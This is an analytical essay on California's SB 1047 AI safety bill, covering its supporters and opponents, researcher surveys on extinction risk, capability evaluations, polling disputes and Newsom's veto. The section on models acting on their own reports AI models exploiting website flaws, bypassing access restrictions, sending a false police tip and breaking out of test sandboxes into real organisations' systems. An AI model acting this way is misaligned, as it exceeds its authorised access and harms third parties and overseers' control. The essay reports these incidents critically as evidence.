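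Anthropic's support for the amended bill was hesitant. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company wasn't certain of this and still found parts of the text concerning or ambiguous. Even this lukewarm support carried some weight, because Anthropic would have had to obey the law. The company also had ties to the network that the critics described, as Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz were among its early investors.

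Musk called it a tough decision but endorsed the bill. Astral Codex Ten found this the most exciting endorsement, because opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of Democrats who disliked progress, and nobody could say that of Musk. He had worried about AI for years, and the bill would have regulated his company, xAI, too. But his support was less independent than it appears, because he was a rival of OpenAI and Astral Codex Ten supposed that Hendrycks, his safety adviser, deserved much of the credit.

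Other late supporters had little to do with AI safety. They included the National Organization for Women, the Los Angeles Times editorial board and SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and broadcasters. More than 120 people in the entertainment industry signed a separate letter, among them Jane Fonda, Mark Ruffalo and J. J. Abrams.

### The opponents and their interests

Eminent researchers also opposed the bill, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, who are among the best-known people in the field. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against it, and Ball put the number of academic critics in the hundreds. University scientists had a professional reason to care, since many of them can study large models closely only if companies release the weights.

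Several of the famous opponents also had money or a job at stake. LeCun worked for Meta, which had built its AI strategy on open-weight models. Ng ran a fund that helps start AI companies. Li's startup, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, was worth more than a billion dollars. But their opposition fit opinions they had expressed for years, just as Hendrycks feared AI long before Gray Swan existed.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had the clearest interest in opposing the bill, because they would have had to pay to comply with it. At least one research paper mistakenly lists OpenAI among the supporters, which is perhaps understandable given how many people who had worked there signed the employees' letter.

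In Congress, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other California Democrats wrote against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi issued her own statement. Ball noted that senior federal politicians seldom comment on state bills and took their intervention as a sign of how serious the matter was. Lofgren and Khanna represent parts of Silicon Valley, so they were also speaking for constituents. Astral Codex Ten, citing only unnamed insiders, repeated a rumour that Pelosi wanted to stop Wiener from taking a House seat that her daughter might seek.

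According to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the letter from the members of Congress and Pelosi's statement both prominently cited a Fortune article in which Li said that the bill would devastate open-source AI. A leading scientist, eight members of Congress and a former Speaker of the House therefore opposed the bill, but much of their argument about open source may come from that one article, which is close to the echo chamber that Ball saw among the doomers.

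Free-market policy groups also opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes a coalition letter in which the American Consumer Institute, the International Center for Law & Economics and others predicted a "chilling effect on AI research" in California and perhaps across the country.

### Allies with different reasons

The actors who backed SB 1047 had different reasons for doing so. Astral Codex Ten wrote that SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom seemed to be mainly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, neither of which the bill addressed. The entertainers' later letter focused more on catastrophe. In his essay after the veto, Ball wrote that Encode Justice had recruited these actors, that some of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophic risk, and that they supported the bill because they disliked AI in general.

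Ball meant this as a criticism, and it is fair to ask what an actor's signature adds to an argument about bioweapons. But the criticism weakens his earlier account, because actors who dismissed catastrophic risk can't have belonged to the "parallel universe" he had described in August. The more a coalition becomes an opportunistic alliance, the less it resembles an insular sect.

The coalition's growth isn't evidence for the sponsors' beliefs about extinction. The National Organization for Women had no special knowledge of whether an AI model might escape human control, and the Los Angeles Times could favour safety testing without forming an opinion on that question. Among the late supporters, only the researchers and laboratory employees had relevant expertise, and equally qualified researchers disagreed with them.

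The opponents also had different reasons for their position. Google wanted to avoid new duties, the Chamber of Progress said the bill favoured companies like Google, and university scientists wanted access to open models. Supporters who treated them all as acting for Andreessen Horowitz made much the same mistake as critics who treated a service workers' union as an arm of effective altruism.

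## What AI researchers believed and what model tests have shown

Famous scientists took both sides over SB 1047, but their positions don't show how many researchers were worried. The best evidence available in 2024 was a survey published a month before Wiener introduced the bill. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The team emailed everyone whose address it could find, offered $50 for taking part, and got replies from 15%.

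### How many researchers took extinction seriously

Nearly every respondent answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
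| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more. When asked about the long-run effects if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. The median estimate was 5%.

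By these figures, many AI researchers in 2023 took extinction seriously, but few expected it. Only one in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more, and 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. If Jeffries was right that Hendrycks put the chance of AI killing everyone at 80%, the head of one of the bill's sponsors was far more pessimistic than the typical researcher. But in its 2023 statement, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety asked only for the risk to be a global priority, so someone who put the chance at 5% could consistently sign it.

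Respondents also rated eleven worrying scenarios. One, in which AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, closely matches the first harm listed in SB 1047, and 73% thought it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

Some of the survey's findings also support the critics. About 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Slightly more said they would be most optimistic with faster AI progress (38%) than with slower progress (35%). Grace and colleagues reported no question about legislation, so a researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance might still have agreed with Andreessen Horowitz about the bill.

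### How far to trust the survey

The 85% of researchers who didn't reply may have been less worried than those who did. But even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the survey still found about 1,000 published AI researchers who put it at 10% or more, which is between 5% and 6% of everyone it reached. The true share is probably much higher. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people already preoccupied with the risks can't have made up most of the sample. Researchers in industry and those with many citations were less likely to reply, but the median answer on extinction was 5% in both industry and academia.

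Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Center for AI Safety, paid for the survey. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Hendrycks and Jaan Tallinn for their help. Anyone who distrusts the bill's sponsors because of these connections has some reason to be wary of the survey too. But the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the question wording and anonymised answers, so readers can check the work.

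These probabilities are unreliable. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median for the narrower question was twice as high, and the same thing happened in the 2022 edition of the survey. Different people answered the two questions, but the team assigned them at random. Many researchers probably have no settled estimate and come up with one when asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

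All this makes the survey poor evidence of how likely extinction is. AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, and no one has a track record of predicting human extinction. But a survey can still test whether an opinion is "fringe" by measuring how many people hold it, even if the opinion is wrong.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field found that many experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were the least concerned. Supporters of SB 1047 could conclude that the less concerned experts hadn't studied the arguments. Ball could reply that people who spend years in a "doomer echo chamber" become doomers. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject, and a single survey can't distinguish between these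 explanations.

Forecasters with no particular stake in AI gave lower numbers than most of the researchers did. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026. AI accounted for about three percentage points of that, more than any other single source.

Self-selection can greatly distort such figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject, using a version of the first question in the table. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, roughly ten times the researchers' median. An opponent who formed an impression of "AI safety people" at gatherings like that one would have judged the attendees correctly but overestimated how much risk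 the typical researcher saw.

### Cyberattacks

In June 2024, Midha called the harms in the bill "largely science fiction", a claim that opinion can't settle. No model had yet done most of what follows, and his phrase was defensible as a description of the models then on sale. But SB 1047 was meant for models more powerful than any that existed when Wiener introduced it, so later models are the fairer test.

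On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. Instead, a programme called Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Its partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

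Withholding a product costs a company sales, which suggests that the fear was sincere, but it is also very good advertising. Outside tests are therefore better evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the model was a step up from its predecessors and significantly better at simulated multi-stage attacks. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, stressed that the tests couldn't establish whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, which was their main limitation.

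*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence and distinguished two skills an attacker needs, finding a software flaw and working out how to exploit it. To measure the second, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Some of the scores came from the AI companies themselves, but the jump was large enough for Epoch to call it unambiguous.

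The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on looking. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than the older tools had.

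Given these results, "science fiction" is no longer an accurate description of AI-assisted cyberattacks. But a benchmark measures what a model can do against a chosen target, and in none of these tests did a model cause damage on the scale of a critical harm. An attacker still needs a target, a motive, and defenders who are slow to patch.

They also don't show that SB 1047 was the right response. Anthropic restricted its model without that law, and Project Glasswing resembles the increased spending on AI for defence that Midha had asked for in 2024. Epoch AI notes the startup AISLE's claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, a law that applied only to the largest models would have missed part of the problem. The bill's supporters could fairly answer that the largest models stand out at exploiting flaws, and that the next company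 to build such a model might have sold it instead of restricting it.

### Biological weapons

The bill's opponents could find some support in a trial run in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

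Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

This comparison suits SB 1047 unusually well because the bill didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It therefore mattered how much help a model gave beyond a search engine. The trial measured almost exactly that, and found that in mid-2025 models did not add very much for beginners.

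However, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. So few people finished in either group that the team calculated the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did get further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

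Other features of the trial limit what it can show about a real attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than what a terrorist would face. But the participants were novices, many didn't use the models very skilfully, and the models are now well over a year old. The team warns against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

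Anthropic reached a more worrying judgement about a newer model, Claude Opus 5. In its system card, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company explains these thresholds in the system card for another model, Mythos 5.1. A model at the lower threshold could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the higher threshold.

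The classification doesn't contradict the trial, which tested whether a group of beginners would succeed more often with a model's help. The classification concerns whether models released a year later could help people with some technical background. A company may also treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, before it has proof. That is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it makes the classification weaker evidence of danger than a positive result from a controlled trial would be.

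Outsiders can check only part of the company's reasoning. In a review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found no automated test for the higher threshold newer than one Anthropic introduced in May 2026 with an earlier model. The combined evidence on biology is weaker than the evidence on hacking. A leading developer takes the danger seriously enough to guard against it, which makes it more than science fiction, but nobody has publicly demonstrated that a current model makes a biological attack much easier. Neither the trial nor the classification covers nuclear or radiological weapons, which the bill also named.

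### Models acting on their own

Midha's Skynet comparison was about AI models going rogue, but SB 1047 more broadly covered critical harms from a model acting with little human supervision. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case.

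Anthropic judged that these actions had "minimal real-world impact", but it withheld the names of the organisations and some details, so outsiders can't easily check that assessment. The police tip is a poor argument for SB 1047 in particular, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models and may well have fallen below the bill's thresholds.

More serious incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing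 partner had left the connection open. In August the company found a fourth incident in transcripts its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found no others as serious or worse.

Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That explanation suits Anthropic, but it is partly persuasive because the models had been told to attack something and given false information about where they were. It doesn't excuse one older model, which recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on, whereas a newer one stopped. An accidental connection also can't explain the results of a British government test, because AISI had deliberately left the internet on. Anthropic's *An alignment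 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the testers told models to hack and switched off the safeguards that protect released products, so the results can't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own in the three incidents it reported in July, and its accounts don't suggest damage anywhere near $500 million. In that sense, Midha's doubts about Skynet have held up. A model that breaks into the wrong company while trying to finish an assigned exercise is very far from one that could exterminate humanity, and these cases do little to help estimate the chance of extinction. But the bill didn't require a model to have its own goals, only to do enormous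 damage with little supervision, and these models did break into real systems without anyone intending it.

The incidents are also relevant to the bill's reporting duty, though lawyers could argue about whether a break-in during a test would have been covered. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

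## What the polls found

In the first half of August 2024, a poll of California voters run by an advocate of AI regulation found 65% support for SB 1047, and another paid for by an opponent of the bill found 28%. If the bill really came from a fringe, ordinary voters might find it strange. Polls could help show whether they did, but only if the pollsters described the bill fairly.

Nearly everyone who commissioned a poll on SB 1047 had taken a side. According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, paid for the earliest poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation to prevent AI catastrophes, published its own polls in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* and *Poll*.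 The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll from Bold Decision, and Rosenblatt (2024) reported the results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

In September another sponsor paid for a national survey, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). That month AIPI also published *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. It wrote the poll's questions with Dean Ball, who had written the Pirate Wires essay against the bill. The Latino Community Foundation (2024), which had registered its support for the bill in June, polled Latino voters.

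| Commissioned by | Pollster | Dates (2024) | Sample | What respondents read | Support–oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | The bill's purpose and main duties, no opposing argument | 77 in support |
| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 California voters | Arguments from both sides | 59–20 |
| AIPI | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Arguments from both sides, at least in a follow-up | 65–25 |
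| California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines and opponents' warnings | 28–46 |
| Latino Community Foundation | BSP Research | Released in September | 902 Latino voters in California | Question 34 of a survey on many topics | 75 in support |
| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | The bill's purpose and main duties, no opposing argument | 78–12, and 80–20 for signing it |
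| AIPI, with Ball | AIPI | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Main provisions and arguments from both sides | 62–25 |

AIPI also released a third poll of its own in late August, which found 70% support.

The 75% comes from *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), a press release about the YouGov poll from the bill's sponsor, Economic Security Project Action. The Latino Community Foundation's own announcement doesn't mention SB 1047. It emphasises that eight in ten Latino voters would be more likely to vote for a candidate who wanted AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", a goal few people would say they opposed. In a breakdown of its July poll, AIPI (2024) put support for the bill among Latino voters at 60%, after they had read arguments from both sides.

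### The Chamber's question

Bold Decision polled voters when the 3 July version of the bill was current. The Chamber described that version in three sentences.

Respondents to the Chamber's poll first read that SB 1047 would set up a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The bill did provide for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which the July text put under a new board. The division could have issued standards, charged developers fees and reset the computing thresholds. But each developer would have written its own safety protocol and would only have had to "consider" the division's guidance. The Chamber also left out that the bill would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time.

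The next sentence, the worst of the three, said that small startups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". Fines that large were possible. The maximum was 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

However, a company that spends $100 million on computing for one model is not a small startup. The smallest companies at risk were those that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model, since the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, only a minimum of 3×10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at that minimum costs $30 million. The largest fines would then have been $3 million and $9 million, if a court counted only the fine-tuning. No company would have been fined for disobeying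 a bureaucrat. The division could advise the Attorney General, who would have had to persuade a court that the developer had broken a duty in the law itself.

In the last sentence, the Chamber told respondents that "some say" such regulations could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Opponents did say so, and at least one founder told Newsom that his company had begun to move. But the Chamber gave respondents no argument on the other side. It never mentioned safety tests, weapons or cyberattacks, so a voter who knew nothing else about the bill couldn't have worked out its purpose.

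The order of the questions made this worse. Just before they read about SB 1047, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years (the state has about 39 million people). The Chamber then asked for their opinion of the bill "given everything you just read".

Rosenblatt also wrote that voters had expressed "great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation, jobs and the economy. None of the five questions printed in the memo asked voters whether they had that concern. The memo attributed it to respondents, although it came from the Chamber's wording of the question.

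### The push-poll dispute

The Chamber promoted its result in a Politico newsletter just before the legislature's final votes but didn't publish the full wording until later that day. Wiener called it the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased". Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the wording came directly from the bill and highlighted its financial penalties.

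Strictly speaking, a push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey, run by people with little interest in the answers. The Chamber's poll was not one, because Bold Decision questioned a real sample and the Chamber wanted the figures. It was a real survey with a heavily loaded question, so the strategist's description fits it better than Wiener's. Davis was right about the penalties, but the July text mentions startups among the companies that should have access to computing power, not as targets for fines. Wiener exaggerated too, since the bill he was authoring at the time did include a new regulator and fines of that size.

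In his *American Prospect* article, Lovely also made a mistake by judging the Chamber's poll question against a version of the bill that didn't exist when voters answered it. He objected that the Attorney General could sue only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Under the July text, that condition applied to court orders, such as an order to shut a model down, but not to fines. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the bill's supporters, lists a limit on fines for harmless violations among the changes Wiener made three days after the poll ended.

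The same amendments also weakened the Chamber's poll. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that they removed the Frontier Model Division. The board survived, but the Chamber's description of the new regulator was nearly two weeks out of date by the time it publicised the poll.

Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, pointed out that even such leading questions had not produced a majority against it. The lack of a majority is weak evidence of how voters would have answered a fair question, because 26% answered "neutral", as many people do when they first read about a law.

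### A supporters' question

In September, YouGov asked almost word for word the question that David Binder Research had asked in May, but with a new opening. By then the bill was on Newsom's desk, so its text was final.

YouGov first told respondents, accurately, that the legislature had passed a bill to regulate AI which could affect the whole country because so many AI companies are based in California. It then said that companies developing "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to test them for safety risks before release. This wording fairly summarized the testing duty and made clear to voters that the bill applied only to the largest models, a fact the Chamber had left out.

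The next sentence was mostly right but made the bill sound milder than it was. Respondents read that a company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if tests showed that its model could cause catastrophic harm. YouGov's examples were disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons. The bill named biological weapons, and an attack on a power grid or on banks could have qualified if it did enough harm. But the bill would also have barred a company from releasing a model if its safeguards left an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had other duties that didn't depend on test results, including yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down.

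YouGov said that the Attorney General could hold companies "accountable" if they failed to test or to adopt safeguards. This was accurate, but "accountable" is a mild word for lawsuits that could bring fines of up to 30% of the computing cost, plus damages. YouGov did not mention the new board, the cost of complying or the effect on open models, and it gave none of the opponents' arguments.

Its wording was much more accurate than the Chamber's. But it described the bill's purpose and said almost nothing about its costs, and few people will tell a pollster that companies shouldn't check whether their products can make biological weapons. Support among Binder's respondents rose from 77% to 82% after they heard more about the bill's core provisions. The memo mentions no opposing argument at that stage either.

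The sponsor's headline figure of 80% came from YouGov's second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and had no "not sure" option. In the first question, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. In the second, 80% said sign and 20% said reject. Support rose by two points and opposition by eight, so the people who had been unsure seem to have leaned against the bill. The 80% figure in the press release doesn't show this. YouGov polled voters from across the United States, most of whom could not vote for or against Newsom.

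### Chance and wording

A margin of error covers only sampling error, the chance variation in who ends up in a sample. The Chamber's 28% has a margin of about 3 points, so sampling error alone would put the true figure between 25% and 31%. AIPI's 65%, from a few days earlier, has a margin of 4.9 points, which gives a range of 60% to 70%. The polls differ by 37 points, far more than the combined margin of about 5.8 points (the square root of 3.09² + 4.9²).

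The bill didn't change between the two polls, since both took place while the July text was current. Both polls surveyed Californians online. The Chamber polled only likely voters and AIPI didn't say that it did, but that difference is unlikely to account for a 37-point gap. Wording and question order are by far the best explanation.

Voters opposed SB 1047 by 18 points in the Chamber's poll and supported it by 40 in AIPI's, a swing of 58 points. In 2026, the polling analyst Morris reported a similar swing between two questions on immigration. One about amnesty for undocumented immigrants produced a two-point lead for the Republican position, while one about a "path to citizenship" produced a 58-point lead for the opposing position.

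AIPI's July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), suggests how the Chamber's emphasis could have had such an effect. The Chamber had described only how the bill would be enforced, and voters in AIPI's poll supported enforcement less than the safety requirements themselves. Requiring safety measures for advanced models had 74% support and only 5% opposition. Creating a new Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance had 53% support, with 13% opposed and 34% unsure.

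The rise in AIPI's figures from 59% in July to 65% in early August does not show that enthusiasm was growing. It could well be chance, since the combined margin of error for the two polls is about 7 points.

Opinions were also fairly weakly held. In July 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it and 38% weren't sure. 47% also said a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. The Chamber found that 87% of voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but this doesn't mean they had heard of SB 1047. Most respondents were probably forming an opinion of the bill from the poll's description of it.

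### The poll that both sides worded

After critics complained about the earlier polls, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Ball. This poll is the most trustworthy because Colson and Ball could each object to wording that favoured the other side, and Ball had no reason to accept questions that would exaggerate support for a bill he wanted to stop. It also surveyed the right people, likely California voters, while the governor was deciding whether to sign the final text.

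The first question listed safety protocols, audits, certification of compliance, a new state board and civil lawsuits by the Attorney General. All of these were in the final text. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, highlights the audits and the board. Colson and Ball then presented the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents consider essential for competition and even for safety research. The supporters' argument, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, came last.

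The result was 62% in favour and 25% against. Support was highest among Democrats, at 68%, but 58% of independents and 53% of Republicans were also in favour.

Critics could still object to the question's wording. It omitted two of the opponents' most common arguments, that startups might suffer and that companies might leave California. It also omitted the bill's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster, which might have increased support. And it presented the supporters' argument last, which can help their side a little in a long question.

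A follow-up question added more of the opponents' arguments, including that laws should deal with AI's current harms and that long-term risks are a matter for the national government. This time 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. In another follow-up, 54% of voters said they worried more about bad actors using AI, while 31% worried more about a concentration of power in big technology companies and closed models, which had been the opponents' main argument in the first question.

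Ball's involvement guarantees only the wording of the questions. AIPI did not say in its announcement that he checked the sample or the weighting. It published the results under its own headline, and it describes its mission as representing public opinion on AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". An organisation with that mission could still do honest fieldwork, but a pollster with no position on AI would have been better.

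AIPI's sample came from online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys and may differ from other voters in ways that weighting can't correct. YouGov noted that its own poll's margin of error doesn't account for bias in who joins a panel. AIPI's poll was also only in English, while the Binder and Latino Community Foundation polls offered Spanish.

AIPI weighted the answers by education, gender, race, past voting and engagement with the survey, but didn't list age. This probably mattered little, because support in the July poll ranged only from 56% to 60% across three age groups. The true level of support could still have differed from 62% by more than the stated margin of 3.5 points. But supporters led by 37 points, so the panel would have had to be very unrepresentative if opponents actually outnumbered supporters.

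### California or Washington

The results of the Chamber's poll and the joint poll appear to conflict on who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% of voters said policies for safe and responsible AI were best addressed at the federal level, and 25% said the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% thought only the federal government should act.

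The same person could easily give both answers. The Chamber asked which level of government would be best, without saying whether the federal government was likely to act. A voter who prefers one national law to fifty state laws should answer "federal". Colson and Ball asked what California should do if no national law came, and that voter might reasonably prefer a state law to none. They also presented the other side's main argument, that separate state laws would create a confusing patchwork and deter innovation.

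The joint question was closer to the choice Newsom faced, because Congress had passed no comparable law and he could sign or veto only a state bill. The Chamber's result is still useful evidence that many voters saw state regulation as second best. Rosenblatt wrote that Californians wanted the federal government to set AI policy and "not California". The Chamber's poll didn't establish that, and 24% of its respondents had no opinion.

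### Naming the backers

The joint poll came closest to testing whether voters cared who was behind the bill. When AIPI named supporters and opponents along with their arguments, 48% sided with the supporters, 33% with the opponents, and 19% were unsure. The named supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the service workers' union. The named opponents included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society organisations, and AI startups and investors.

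Nearly all of the drop came from Democrats. Among them, 61% agreed with the supporters when the question included arguments but no names, and 50% did when it also included names. Among Republicans, the figure went from 46% to 47%. Some Democrats may have followed Pelosi or recoiled from Musk, but this is only a plausible reading, because the arguments in the two questions were not identical and the margins of error are wider for each party than for the whole sample.

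If it is right, knowing who supported a bill did influence voters, and attacking those supporters was not a foolish tactic. But the people named were not the ones Ball, Chau and Jeffries had attacked. AIPI's account of the list doesn't mention Hendrycks, any of the three sponsoring organisations, or effective altruism.

No known poll question on SB 1047 used the word "doomer" or "cult" or mentioned human extinction. The closest wording was in AIPI's July and early August polls, which included an argument from opponents that the bill's supporters were "fear mongering". In July, 57% agreed more with the supporters' arguments and 16% with the opponents', and in August the split was 70% to 16%. These figures can't show what voters thought of that accusation, because the polls combined it with claims about innovation and, in July, about red tape, small developers and companies leaving the state.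 A voter could have rejected the opponents' combined argument and still thought the supporters were alarmists.

AIPI says that part of its purpose is to reduce the risk of extinction, but its poll questions based the supporters' case on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Chau would presumably have seen this as more evidence that the bill's supporters were hiding their real concern. The description was also accurate, because SB 1047 names those harms and never mentions extinction. The 62% who supported the bill in the joint poll were supporting rules for large AI models, and their answers don't show how many of them shared Hendrycks's fears.

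There is no good evidence on whether the "doomer" and "cult" rhetoric turned voters against SB 1047, because neither side seems to have run an experiment to test this. A pollster could have given the same description of the bill to two random halves of a sample and told only one half that the bill's sponsors feared human extinction, or that critics called them doomers. Any difference in support between the halves would have measured the effect of those words.

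## Why Newsom vetoed the bill, and what he signed later

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should guard against an AI catastrophe but objected to the bill's method. He called the bill "well-intentioned". The message does not contain the words "cult", "doomer", "science fiction" or "existential", and it does not mention effective altruism or the bill's sponsors.

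### The veto message

Newsom's longest objection was to how the bill chose which models to cover. The bill used training cost and computing power, but he preferred to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

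Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had also complained about the threshold, but Midha feared that it would soon cover ordinary models, while Newsom feared that it would miss dangerous ones. The obvious way to address Newsom's concern is a law that also covers smaller developers, which few startups would have welcomed.

It is also an odd reason for a veto, because even if small models might be dangerous, regulating the large ones would still address part of the danger. Newsom's argument works only if regulating large models would have made people stop worrying about small ones, and he gave no evidence that it would. His factual point that small models might be dangerous has held up better, at least if AISLE is right that small open models can spot software flaws.

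Newsom also faulted the bill for ignoring whether an AI system was used in a high-risk environment, helped make critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed most closely with the critics here, since Jeffries had asked lawmakers to regulate uses of AI and Midha had wanted no liability "at the model layer". The law firm Covington & Burling likened Newsom's approach to that of Colorado's AI law, SB 205, which is also risk-based.

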